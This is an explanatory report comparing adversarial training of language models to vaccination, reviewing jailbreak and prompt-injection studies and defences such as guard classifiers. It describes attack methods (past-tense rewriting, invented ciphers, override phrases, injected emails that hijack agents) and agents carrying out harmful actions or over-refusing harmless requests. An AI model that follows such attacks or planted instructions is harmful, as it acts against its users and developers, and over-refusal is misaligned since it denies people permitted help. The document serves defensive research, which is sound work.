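# Does exposure to attacks make deployed language models immune? Adversarial training compared with vaccination

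## What is a naive population, and what would it mean for a language model to be one?

In epidemiology, a naive population is one whose members have never been exposed to a particular pathogen and so have no specific immunity to it. When the pathogen arrives, it can make people of all ages ill at once. Survivors often keep some protection, and a vaccine can give similar protection without the illness.

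Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, go through a cycle that looks similar. People find inputs that make a model do what its developer or user does not want, developers train the model against those inputs, and then people find new ones. Researchers describe this cycle with terms from disease, such as pathogens, vaccinated agents and immunity. If the comparison holds, a model trained on many past attacks should be hard to attack, and a new technique should do most of its damage before anyone has trained against it. Otherwise, developers and users may be relying on protection they don't have.

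### Susceptibility, immunity and spread

Epidemiologists usually divide a population into compartments by each person's status for one disease. *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* (Lee, Nande and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical version. Susceptible people can catch the disease. Infected people have it and, after a latent period, pass it on. Recovered people have had it and, in this model, can never catch it again. In a naive population, everyone starts out susceptible.

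How fast the disease spreads from there depends on the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when everybody else is susceptible. An outbreak tends to grow if R0 is above one and to die out if it is below. R0 depends as much on how often people meet as on the germ itself. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, cite a review in which the feasible values for measles ran from 3.7 to 203.3. They also correct the common mistake of saying that vaccination lowers R0, which by definition assumes that nobody is immune. Vaccination lowers the effective reproduction number, which counts new infections per case in the actual population. Herd immunity occurs when enough people are immune to hold that number below one, so that the disease cannot sustain itself and even the unvaccinated are fairly safe.

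Immunity can be active or passive. In active immunity, the body makes its own antibodies, either after having the disease (natural immunity) or after receiving a killed or weakened form of the organism (vaccine-induced immunity). The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia describes a vaccine as a controlled exposure, in which the immune system forms a memory of the organism without the risks of a real infection. Active immunity takes weeks to develop and can last for life. Passive immunity comes from antibodies made outside the body, such as those a baby gets from its mother. It works immediately but wears off within weeks or months.

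Antibodies are also specific. For example, antibodies against measles don't protect someone exposed to mumps, according to *Immunity Types* by the CDC, the US public health agency. Protection sometimes extends to other diseases. This is called cross-protection, and its extent depends on how similar the two pathogens are. Antibodies to one strain of influenza may help against a closely related strain, according to the science site Technology Networks.

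Vaccines can also fail in different ways, which a single efficacy figure doesn't distinguish. A vaccine that prevents 80 percent of infections might be leaky, cutting every recipient's risk by 80 percent at each exposure, or all-or-nothing, protecting 80 percent of recipients completely and leaving the other 20 percent as vulnerable as before. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers usually don't know which type they have, or what mixture, because finding out would mean following the same people through repeated, known exposures. The distinction is important for people who are exposed often, since Edlefsen (2014) observes in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate* that a leaky vaccine protects them less well than it protects people with few exposures.

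### The dispute over virgin soil

The best-known version of this idea comes from the historian Alfred Crosby, who in 1976 defined "virgin soil epidemics" as those that strike people who have had no previous contact with the disease and are therefore "immunologically almost defenseless". He was writing about the Americas, where Indigenous populations fell by as much as 95 percent in the first century after Columbus.

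Iceland is a clearer example. The island had too few people for smallpox to circulate permanently, so generations grew up without being exposed to it. When the disease returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed about 18,000 of roughly 50,000 people in a single year. Icelanders had not had the childhood infection that most people on the continent had survived. A lack of European genes is unlikely to explain the deaths, since Icelanders were Europeans.

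The Icelandic case comes from Jones (2003), in *Virgin Soils Revisited*, the best-known critique of how historians have used Crosby's idea. Jones, a physician and historian, accepts that introduced diseases killed enormous numbers of American Indians and that many of these diseases were new to them. But he objects to the claim that they had "no immunity" because it conflates several mechanisms. Innate immunity is the heritable ability to recognise broad classes of microbe, whether or not the body has met them before, and natural selection can shape it. Adaptive immunity is a response to a specific pathogen that each person has to acquire. A population could be short of either, or hunger and exhaustion could have weakened otherwise healthy immune systems.

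Jones finds little support for the genetic version. The geneticist James Neel studied a first measles outbreak among the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil in 1968 and, though many died, found no sign of innate susceptibility. Smallpox and measles had probably reached Europe only in the second or third century, which left little time for natural selection to make Europeans resistant. A lack of adaptive immunity is a more plausible explanation, and Jones thinks it probably did leave American societies vulnerable to some diseases. But long experience of other diseases would have helped Europeans less than the theory implies, because influenza changes its surface and reinfects people, colds keep coming back, and most bacterial infections leave little protection.

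He contrasts this with the conditions in which people fell ill. When a whole village is sick at once, nobody is left to nurse the patients or harvest the crops. Malnutrition weakens the immune response, and colonisation brought war, displacement and forced labour. Death tolls varied far more than a shared biological weakness would suggest. Along the Peruvian coast, 58 people died for each survivor, compared with 3.4 in the Peruvian highlands. People from disease-experienced populations also died in huge numbers when conditions were bad enough. At Jamestown, the English colony in Virginia, 80 percent of the colonists died between 1607 and 1625.

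Jones concludes that the relative shares of biological and social causes remain in doubt and probably always will, though readers sometimes take him to have shown that social causes explain most of the deaths. Even the low figure for the highlands means that about three quarters of the people died, and he grants that one can defend either a common biological vulnerability or a common experience of hunger and upheaval as the reason the minimum was so high. He also points out that Crosby himself had played down genetic weakness and stressed the environment, which later writers tended to leave out. The disagreement has continued since both papers. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* still describes innate susceptibility as the most widely accepted explanation, with interconnected social causes as the rival.

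Better records do not fully settle the question either. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, compiled 117 epidemics that struck 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. Mortality fell steeply with the time since a society's first peaceful contact with outsiders, from about 26 percent at contact to a projected 1 percent a century later, although the data scatter widely around that curve. Either growing immunity or better medical care would produce this pattern, and Walker and colleagues say that they cannot separate the two. Their most telling evidence is anecdotal. Hill, who was present at several first contacts, reports that round-the-clock treatment and extra food brought deaths close to zero. In one group of 25 Northern Ache, contacted in Paraguay in 1978, one person died. Among the Yora in Peru,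 missionaries gave good care for up to six months and then went on leave, and dozens of people died within weeks, far too soon for anyone's genes or childhood exposure to have changed.

### Attacks on language models

A language model produces text according to its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

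In prompt injection, the victim is the user. An attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against the user's wishes. The user may only have asked for a summary of their inbox. The risk is greater when the model is an agent, meaning that it can run programs, send messages or make purchases as well as write replies.

Attacks that use the same technique form an attack family. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) mentions two simple families, in which the attacker phrases a forbidden request in another language or writes it in base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

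Papers differ on what counts as achieving the goal in that definition, and this affects the success rates they report. *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful whenever the model's reply does not open with one of a list of stock refusals, so a rambling, useless answer counts against the model. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests agents and counts only prohibited actions that the agent carried out, as recorded in a protected log. A rate measured one way is therefore a poor guide to what the rate would be if measured the other way.

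Adversarial training is the defence that this report compares with vaccination. The developer collects attacks, pairs each with the response that the model should have given, and adjusts the weights until the model tends to give that response. The right response to a jailbreak is usually to refuse, while the right response to a prompt injection is to continue the user's task and ignore the planted instructions. Developers normally mix in harmless requests, because a model trained only on attacks may start to refuse anything that resembles one, a side effect called over-refusal.

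Other defences leave the weights unchanged. The most common is a guard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it judges to be an attack or harmful. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, as durable protection because the model afterwards needs no outside help, whereas many of the alternatives require extra computation for every query. "Durable" here means that the change stays in the weights, though it may become less useful if the attacks in circulation change.

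### What corresponds to what

The obvious candidate for the host is a model version, meaning one set of weights, which a developer may run as thousands of copies at once. The pathogen is then an attack family, adversarial training is the vaccine, and the trained weights hold the immune memory. A model is naive to an attack family if nobody has trained it on that family.

A naive model still has some defences if it has had ordinary safety training, and it will refuse many attacks of kinds it has never seen. Jones remarks that people, too, all have some immune defences, except those with a few rare genetic conditions. The model's general ability to refuse attacks roughly corresponds to innate immunity, while what it gains from training on a specific family of attacks is closer to adaptive immunity. The distinction is blurry because both are stored in the same weights and produced by the same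 training procedure.

Some researchers choose a different host, which changes what "immunity" means. For Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, the host is a single agent session whose weights never change. A session becomes infected when it takes up an unsafe plan from another agent's messages or files, and it recovers when it drops the plan. They state that their account does not require lasting immunity after recovery. *AgentWorm* (2026), which models attacks that pass from agent to agent, likewise treats cleaned agents as immediately susceptible again. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) does allow recovered agents some immunity, but it decays when the context window overflows. The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once, so this kind of immunity lasts only while the text that provides it stays in the window.

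The pathogen is probably the loosest match. A virus copies itself inside its host, and the copies infect new hosts. An ordinary jailbreak reaches a second model only because a person read about it and typed it in, so R0 has no direct equivalent except when injected instructions make one agent pass them on to others. Viruses also mutate at random, and selection keeps the variants that escape the immune system, whereas a human attacker can look at a refusal, form a theory of what caused it and deliberately try something else. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* notes that even bloggers can keep their working jailbreaks up to date, while building a defence takes substantial effort. *SoK* explains that attackers have this advantage because they need to find only one way through.

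Guard classifiers resemble passive immunity because they supply protection made elsewhere and work immediately, without training the model they protect. Unlike transferred antibodies, which fade, a guard stays in place as long as the developer keeps running it.

All copies of one model version are identical, which is true of no human group. The virologist Francis Black proposed that a lesser degree of similarity harmed American populations, because measles can adapt to one host's immune system and then cause a more severe infection in the next host if that host's immune system is similar. Jones regards this as plausible but speculative. The corresponding claim about copies of a model is close to obvious. An attack that works against one copy will tend to work against every other copy in the same setting, though it may not work every time, because models usually pick their words with some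 randomness. All-or-nothing protection also has to mean something different for a model. A vaccine may work in 80 percent of people and fail in the rest, but identical copies can't be divided this way. The division has to be between kinds of input, so that some variants of the attack never work and others work as well as they did before the training.

### Exposure alone teaches a deployed model nothing

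A person who survives smallpox becomes immune through the infection itself, whether or not any doctor knows about the case. A deployed model's weights do not change while it is in use, so even a million successful attacks leave it no more resistant to the next one. To protect it, someone has to notice the attack, work out what the model should have done, train the model on it, check that the new version still answers harmless requests, and release the update.

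*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* gives an example of how long that can take. For 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024, a short, widely known phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions would override the developer's instructions on OpenAI's leading models. A human population exposed to the same germ daily for two years would mostly have become immune or died.

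What a model reads during a session can make it act worse later in that session, an effect closer to contagion than to inoculation. Wu and colleagues gave agents a record of unsafe work already in progress and told them to continue. Across four model set-ups and 20 scenarios, the agents did harm in 40 to 95 percent of cases after this exposure, compared with 0 to 5 percent of normal tasks.

Yu and colleagues have tried to close the gap with a system that monitors a model's replies for signs that a jailbreak has worked. When it detects one, it stores the attack with a refusal and fine-tunes the model on the stored pairs while the model remains in service. The training changes only a small add-on in the final layers, so that it does not disturb the detector, which reads from the middle of the network. After about ten detected attacks, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell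 to nearly zero. This is the nearest thing to natural immunity in a language model, and Yu and colleagues describe it in those terms. It remains an experiment on fairly small open models, and the model cannot learn from attacks that the detector misses.

The separation also has advantages that immune systems lack. Developers can write attacks themselves and train on them before anyone has used them in earnest, so a model may be vaccinated against an attack before it is a real threat. An attack on one user can also lead to protection for everyone, because when a developer ships new weights, every copy it hosts changes together. When a person recovers from measles, only that person becomes immune, and health workers have to vaccinate the others one at a time. The developer can't update copies outside its control, so anyone who has downloaded an older version of an open model still has a susceptible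 one.

### Five predictions

The comparison implies claims that experiments can test, and the historians' dispute suggests how to test them. Suppose that old attacks mostly fail against this year's models and new ones often succeed. Training on the old attacks may explain this, but the new attacks may also be cleverer, or the developer may have added a guard classifier or improved the model in general. Walker and colleagues face the same problem in explaining falling death rates. The harm that follows a successful attack is also an unreliable measure of susceptibility, because an agent that can only read email will do less damage than an equally susceptible one that can also send it. The best evidence therefore comes from testing the same model on the same attacks with and without the training.

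1. *New attacks succeed most against untrained models.* If naivety is what makes a model vulnerable, an attack family should do better against models that have never trained on it than against otherwise similar models that have.

2. *Training on an attack protects against it.* The model should resist fresh examples of the family as well as the examples from its training, which it might merely have memorised. A lower success rate would confirm the prediction but would leave open whether the protection is leaky or all-or-nothing, and an attacker who can try again at little cost will care a great deal which it is.

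3. *Protection extends to related attacks.* Biology leads one to expect patchy results here, with some help between neighbouring strains of influenza and none between mumps and measles. Biologists can compare pathogens by their proteins. Nobody has an equally good measure of how closely two jailbreaks are related, so a test is convincing only if the researchers settle what counts as a separate family before they see the results.

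4. *Protection lasts.* It could fail in two ways. Later training for some other purpose might wear it away, much as antibodies fade, or the attacks might drift until the old training no longer fits them, as happens with influenza.

5. *Protection shields others.* Herd immunity works because each immune person removes a link from a chain of infection, and above a certain share of immune people the chain breaks. For models, the prediction is that training one makes attacks on other models, or on the people who use them, rarer or less successful. It is the boldest of the five, given that most attacks do not travel from model to model at all.

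## Are models hit hardest by attacks they have not met, and does training on an attack protect them?

The first prediction is hard for outsiders to test, because developers rarely publish what they train on. Most researchers have compared successive versions of the same product, assuming that each later version was probably trained on the attacks that were public during its development. The second prediction is easier to test, since researchers can do the training themselves.

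### Old attacks on new versions

The models in the best-known comparison of this kind are now several generations old. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models that then ran ChatGPT. They asked each version 100 questions that it should not have answered directly, first alone and then inside a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. This jailbreak had the most votes in a large public collection. With it, GPT-4 answered 78 percent of the questions directly in March but only 31 percent in June. GPT-3.5 barely changed, from 100 to 96 percent.

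The study can't show whether OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on a famous jailbreak, because OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed. GPT-4 had also become more cautious about the same questions without the jailbreak, answering 21 percent of them in March and 5 percent in June. That drop was proportionally larger than the one with the jailbreak, so more caution in general could explain the whole result. GPT-4 had also become worse at following instructions, which could have weakened a jailbreak that tells the model to play a part. For example, it followed 99.5 percent of instructions on how to format a yes-or-no answer in March and 0.5 percent in June.

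Other studies from the same period suggest more specifically that the defences were tied to particular attacks. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tested three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 with handwritten jailbreaks and with attacks that a program generated anew for each version. Between March and November, the success rate of the handwritten jailbreaks fell from 77.2 to 66.1 to 51.3 percent, while that of the newly generated attacks stayed above 80 percent. If the model had become more cautious in general, both rates should have fallen. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that jailbreaks from the major online communities stopped working on the November version, which refused even to add 1 and 1 when the sum appeared inside one of them. Since the request was harmless, the jailbreak text must have triggered the refusal. An undisclosed safeguard in front of the model may have been responsible, in which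 case the model itself had not learned to resist the jailbreaks.

*JailbreakRadar* (2024) retested known attacks every two weeks and found a similar pattern. On GPT-3.5, all but one became less successful over time. The exception uses a second model to keep rewriting the prompt in response to the target's replies, so in a sense the attack is always new. Success rates on GPT-4 were more stable.

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) compares an old attack and a new one on the same two models. The old attack, which adds a string of odd characters to a harmful request, succeeded on 47 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1 percent of requests to the later GPT-4o. The new attack, which puts the request in the past tense, succeeded on 47 percent and 65 percent respectively, according to the same automated judge. Andriushchenko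 and Flammarion take this to show that developers patch known attacks while their models remain open to new ones. They are probably right, but there is another possible reason why the old attack worked so much better on GPT-3.5. Researchers had optimised the strings on Vicuna, an open model trained on conversations with ChatGPT. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) notes that such attacks transfer best when the model they were optimised on was distilled from the target, so GPT-3.5 may have been unusually vulnerable to them.

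Differences in measurement also explain some of the apparent decline in attack success. Huang, Li and Tang mention an attack that reportedly succeeded 94 percent of the time on an early release of GPT-4o. When they ran it on the August 2024 release, it succeeded 34 percent of the time. They credit stronger safety tuning, but they also had people check the replies and remove false positives. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models, counting an attack as successful only if the reply fully answered the harmful question. Several attacks succeeded much less often than their inventors had reported. Even so, newer models generally resisted attacks better than older ones, especially within the same family.

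A later release is not always safer against an old technique. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes a persuasion attack that makes one attempt and doesn't adjust to the reply. It succeeded in 0.42 percent of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and in 7.63 percent against the later Fable 5.1. Attacks of this type have been public since 2024, so Anthropic could have trained on them.

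Expert testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded the largest improvement, measured by how long they need to break a model. According to Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, one model took them about 10 minutes because it was vulnerable to a public attack they already knew. Another model, released six months later, took over seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse, and adds that the institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. The first model also shows that an attack can be public for some time without anyone training a particular model to resist it.

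Davies attributes the improvement to targeted investment in separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. His evidence is that, on one model, his team needed around five hours to get answers about biological misuse and around 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The model is equally capable in both cases, so capability can't explain the gap. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the classifiers.

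### Models that resist because they cannot follow the attack

Capability matters differently for attacks that work only if the target understands them. A weak model may resist such an attack without having trained on anything like it. Similarly, a virus can't infect a species whose cells lack the receptor it binds to, but that resistance doesn't come from exposure.

Huang, Li and Tang designed an attack called bijection learning, in which the attacker teaches the model an invented cipher during the conversation and then makes a harmful request in that cipher. A program can generate endless new ciphers and adjust their difficulty. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least one of 20 ciphers worked for 86.3 percent of 320 harmful requests, while 11 older encoding attacks combined worked for 20.9 percent. The new ciphers, which no developer could have seen, did far better than published attacks of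 the same general kind, as the first prediction implies, but they also had more attempts.

Huang, Li and Tang gave harder and harder ciphers to two smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The attack success rate rose and then fell to zero, because the models couldn't learn the harder ciphers and produced gibberish. Refusals also fell to zero, so the models had not become any better at recognising the attack. Counting only successful attacks would have made them appear perfectly safe.

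Huang, Li and Tang also argue that vulnerability keeps rising with ability, but this claim is much less well supported than the claim that a model must be able to follow the attack. The evidence comes mainly from a comparison on 35 requests with six attempts each, in which attacks on the most capable model in a family had the highest peak success rate. In their larger test, with more attempts, GPT-4o did slightly better than the smaller GPT-4o mini, giving in on 59.1 percent of requests compared with 64.1 percent.

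Huang, Li and Tang also suggest that encoding attacks work by overloading the model. It has to translate, write an answer and judge whether the request is harmful all at once, and the judging suffers. In support, they show that models get worse at ordinary exam questions as the cipher gets harder. The usual explanation is the naive-population hypothesis, in which the model's general training covered the encoding but its safety training did not. If overload is the cause, training on ciphers might protect a model less than training on simpler attacks does.

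The same confounder affects tests of prompt injection, where an attack counts as successful only if the agent does what the attacker wanted. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for agents, found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and that weak ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) hid malicious instructions in the descriptions of an agent's tools. The five most capable models carried them out in over 89 percent of cases, while some weaker ones were safe only because they lost track of the steps. In *INFUSE* (2026), injections compromised GPT-5 in 26.3 percent of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4 percent, but this gap does not show that the smaller model had better training.

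*Prompt Infection* (2024) recorded why attacks failed when injections passed from one agent to another. The attacks succeeded less often against GPT-3.5 than against GPT-4o, but GPT-3.5 more often tried to follow the injected instructions and got them wrong. GPT-4o more often ignored the attack, in 66 percent of cases when the injection was designed to copy itself. GPT-4o therefore had more of the ability that corresponds to immunity, but it could also do more damage when an attack succeeded.

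Capability can also protect a model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another as human testers would, using more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Success rates dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Whether capability makes a model more or less vulnerable therefore seems to depend on the type of attack, because a cipher needs a capable target, while manipulation needs an attacker at least as capable as its target. A model's susceptibility to an attack can thus change a great deal between versions even if its exposure to that attack has not changed.

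### Training on the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion avoided most of these problems by training the model themselves. Their figures are also out of date, since the newest models in the study are from 2024, but the design is still one of the clearest.

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each of 100 harmful requests as a question about the past, up to 20 times. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4, acting as the judge, found that any of the rewrites got a harmful answer. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1 percent for direct requests to 88 percent in the past tense, and a single rewrite worked 57 percent of the time. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 0 to 53 percent. The filters that OpenAI had put in front of its o1 models blocked 78 percent of the direct requests but only 27 percent of the past-tense ones. The attack took no skill and worked on models from several companies, as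 one would expect in a population with no previous exposure to it.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each paired with a one-line refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training mix. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
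|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training on a few hundred examples stopped the attack almost completely. (The 2 percent in the fourth row is one success in 50 test requests.) The model had not seen the test requests, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden questions, although the same rewriting model had produced both the training and the test examples. But at the lowest setting that brought the attack's success rate to zero, the model also refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests.

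This may be due more to the training data than to adversarial training itself. Every past-tense rewrite in the data was paired with a refusal, and the rest of the data consisted of general conversations that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had not chosen to resemble the attacks. The model therefore had little from which to learn the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. They think more data would improve the trade-off.

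### One example of each attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, wanted to know how little exposure is enough. They imitate a developer who notices a new jailbreak in use and wants to block it quickly:

1. The developer observes one successful attack from each of six strategies.
2. A language model summarises how each example works, then writes about 1,000 similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests.
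3. The developer fine-tunes a guard classifier on these attacks together with harmless queries, and sets its threshold so that it refuses about as often as before.
4. The researchers attack again, using fresh examples of the same strategies and variants that the guard has not seen.

The strategies cover much of what attackers were using at the time. In one, an attacking model keeps refining its prompt. The others hide the request inside a writing or coding task, ask the model to attach a warning instead of refusing, fill the prompt with examples of a model complying, lead up to the request over several turns, or encode it. The variants are similar, with changes such as a different code, more examples or deliberate misspellings. The guard, an 8-billion-parameter model called Llama Guard 2, screened inputs for GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the three target models, which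 did not change.

With one observed example per strategy, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the variants. Most of the generalization beyond the original example came from the generated attacks. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the guard on copies of the single observed example, 12 percent of attacks still succeeded, averaged over both test sets, compared with about 1.3 percent when they used the full 1,000 generated attacks per strategy. Using a more capable model to write the examples also helped, though less consistently.

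They compared this with four cheaper defences. In one, a language model wrote text-matching rules to filter out the attacks. Rules written from a single example cut the success rate of attacks using the same strategies more than 15-fold, but were much less effective against the variants. The worry about memorisation is justified here, because a defence can do very well against the attack that prompted it by learning only how that attack is worded.

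Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly, a much better result than in the past-tense study, but this test was easier. Peng and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations from which its creators had filtered out inappropriate content, so few of the queries would have looked like attacks. The guard also trained on WildChat queries, which were probably new to it. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, it may partly have learned what WildChat looks like.

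The more serious limitation is that the researchers fixed the variants in advance and did not write them against the updated guard. The 15-fold figure therefore comes from a static test, and an attacker who could probe the new defence might do considerably better. The method also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. And it allows a first attack to succeed, which Peng and colleagues admit makes it unsuitable on its own where one harmful answer could do great damage.

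### Newer systems

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5-Mini, before and after training it to put instructions from its developer above those from users, and both above anything it reads in a tool's output. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses instead of showing it what to write, and generated new attacks during training. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, so failures fell by nearly two thirds. Unsafe behaviour dropped from 6.6 to 0.7 percent, while helpfulness in the safety tests improved. This is good evidence that such training need not make a model refuse too much. The average combines attacks like those in the training with quite different ones, so we can't tell from it how much protection the model gained against any one family.

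Developers can train a model against an attack before anyone has used it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained to find injections that would hijack the company's browser agent. The model found a new class of attack. In a demonstration, an email planted in a user's inbox led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and gave it to all users. It strengthened other safeguards in the same update and published no success rates from before or after, so readers cannot tell how much the training contributed.

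*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed a small guard classifier sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor through six updates between April and June 2026. Each update responded to a threat that the current version had let through or mishandled in customers' traffic. Three of the threats were jailbreak techniques, and the other three were kinds of harmful content that the guard had never learned to recognise. For each threat, a set of language models wrote about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and the company retrained the guard on the most useful of them together with everything from earlier rounds.

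This design is more informative than a before-and-after comparison because the threats entered training at different times. At each update, the threats not yet added serve as a control group. If the guard were just improving in general, its scores on all the threats should have risen together. The scores below are F1 scores (100 is perfect), which combine the share of harmful inputs that the guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

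| Threat, in order of training | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 |
| Misinformation about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation causing physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Mathematical notation | 58 | 69 | 97 |

The guard's scores on the threats rose slowly before it was trained on them, then jumped once it was. The guard also did well on published attacks that use the same three jailbreak techniques, although the company had not trained it on those attacks. On the one that uses mathematical notation, it scored between 71 and 78 until the last update and 92 afterwards. This is the strongest support for the second prediction outside a laboratory, though it comes from people with a stake in the product.

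The role-play result complicates the first prediction. The original guard already caught 97 percent of harmful role-play, but it also blocked 67 percent of harmless role-play. Training left the detection rate almost unchanged and cut false alarms to 2 percent. A guard that has not met a style of attack can therefore fail by blocking harmless requests in that style, as well as by letting attacks through. The training data probably explains why training reduced over-refusal in this guard but increased it in the past-tense model. Ming and colleagues included harmless requests in the same style as the attacks, so that the guard could not treat the style itself as a sign of harm.

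An update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when the company's staff did the work by hand. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that adapts faster. It detects unusual inputs and trains on them, and it needed a median of two training steps to reach its best performance on a new jailbreak family. But when Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their own threats, it never reacted to the two kinds of misinformation, which looked like ordinary text, so it never improved on them.

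Sangfor's system relies on people to confirm each new threat, partly to make it harder for attackers to poison the training data. Over the two months, it dealt with 14 of 15 threats without further help. The exception was an attack written in a language with little training data. The models that wrote the examples were weak in that language too, and after two failed attempts the company handed the problem back to its staff.

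## Does training on some attacks protect against attack families the model has never met?

The training described in the last section protected models mainly against attacks they had trained on and close variants of these. Sangfor's guard improved only a little on each threat until the company trained it on that threat, and in *Rapid Response* the guard had already seen an example of each strategy the variants used. The third, more ambitious prediction is that training on some attack families also protects against others. If this were true, the model population would already be partly immune to a new technique, and developers would not have to wait for each attack to appear.

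An attack can be new to a model in two ways, and studies of cross-protection often test only one of them. An unseen attack was left out of the training data, as when researchers train on five families and test on a sixth. An adaptive attack is one that someone developed against the trained model itself, keeping whatever worked. The medical equivalents would be testing a vaccine against a strain from another region and against one that had evolved among vaccinated people. A model can resist nearly every unseen attack and still be vulnerable to an adaptive one, because nobody chose the unseen attacks to get past its defences.

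### New attacks from old parts

The most developed case for cross-protection comes from Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. Their hypothesis is that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of techniques from earlier ones. For example, two separately published attacks both present the harmful request as academic work. A model that has trained on the parts should then have some protection against whatever attackers build from them. They tested the hypothesis in three steps:

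1. An automated pipeline broke down the attacks in 32 papers, published between November 2022 and November 2024, into 16,901 "skills". Each skill is a single manoeuvre, such as the academic pretext.
2. Many skills overlapped, so the researchers compressed them with dictionary learning. This method looks for a small set of basic elements such that a weighted mixture of a few elements comes close to each original item. They ended up with about 397 elements, which language models described in words.
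3. The dictionary used only attacks from before 15 August 2024. The researchers then tried to rebuild the skills found in later attacks from its elements.

Rebuilding a later skill took only five to seven dictionary elements on average. As more of the earlier attacks were added to the dictionary, its score for explaining the later ones rose and then levelled off. The project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu* presents this as the core evidence that attacks are becoming less novel.

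That reading is plausible, but the levelling-off shows only that adding more old attacks no longer helps to explain new ones. There may be little left to explain, or this method may be unable to capture the rest, however many attacks are added. The attacks also came from research papers that build on each other, so these attacks may resemble one another more than attacks in general do.

A short list of elements can still produce many different attacks, because there are about 80 billion ways to choose five elements from 397. A model might recognise each element and still fail on a combination that wasn't in its training.

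Training models with the dictionary is therefore a more direct test than using it to describe attacks. Dabas and colleagues combined elements of the dictionary to rewrite harmful requests, then trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, on the results. The trained models gave fewer harmful answers to unseen attacks, including some that spanned several turns of conversation, and still rarely refused harmless requests. One of them resisted most attack families better than o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, and refused harmless requests about as often as o4-mini did.

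The comparisons also suggest what produced the improvement. Covering more skills helped in a way that adding more data did not. Resisting elaborate attacks required training on combinations of several skills, which fits the worry that learning each skill separately is not enough. The attack techniques in the test all predate the trained models, so nobody had designed them to get around this training. The result is therefore good evidence about unseen attacks but little evidence about adaptive ones.

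### Protection without training on any jailbreak

Some resistance to unseen attacks may not depend on exposure to other attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it isn't adversarial training in the usual sense. The defence selects a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and learns when to amplify or weaken each one's output.

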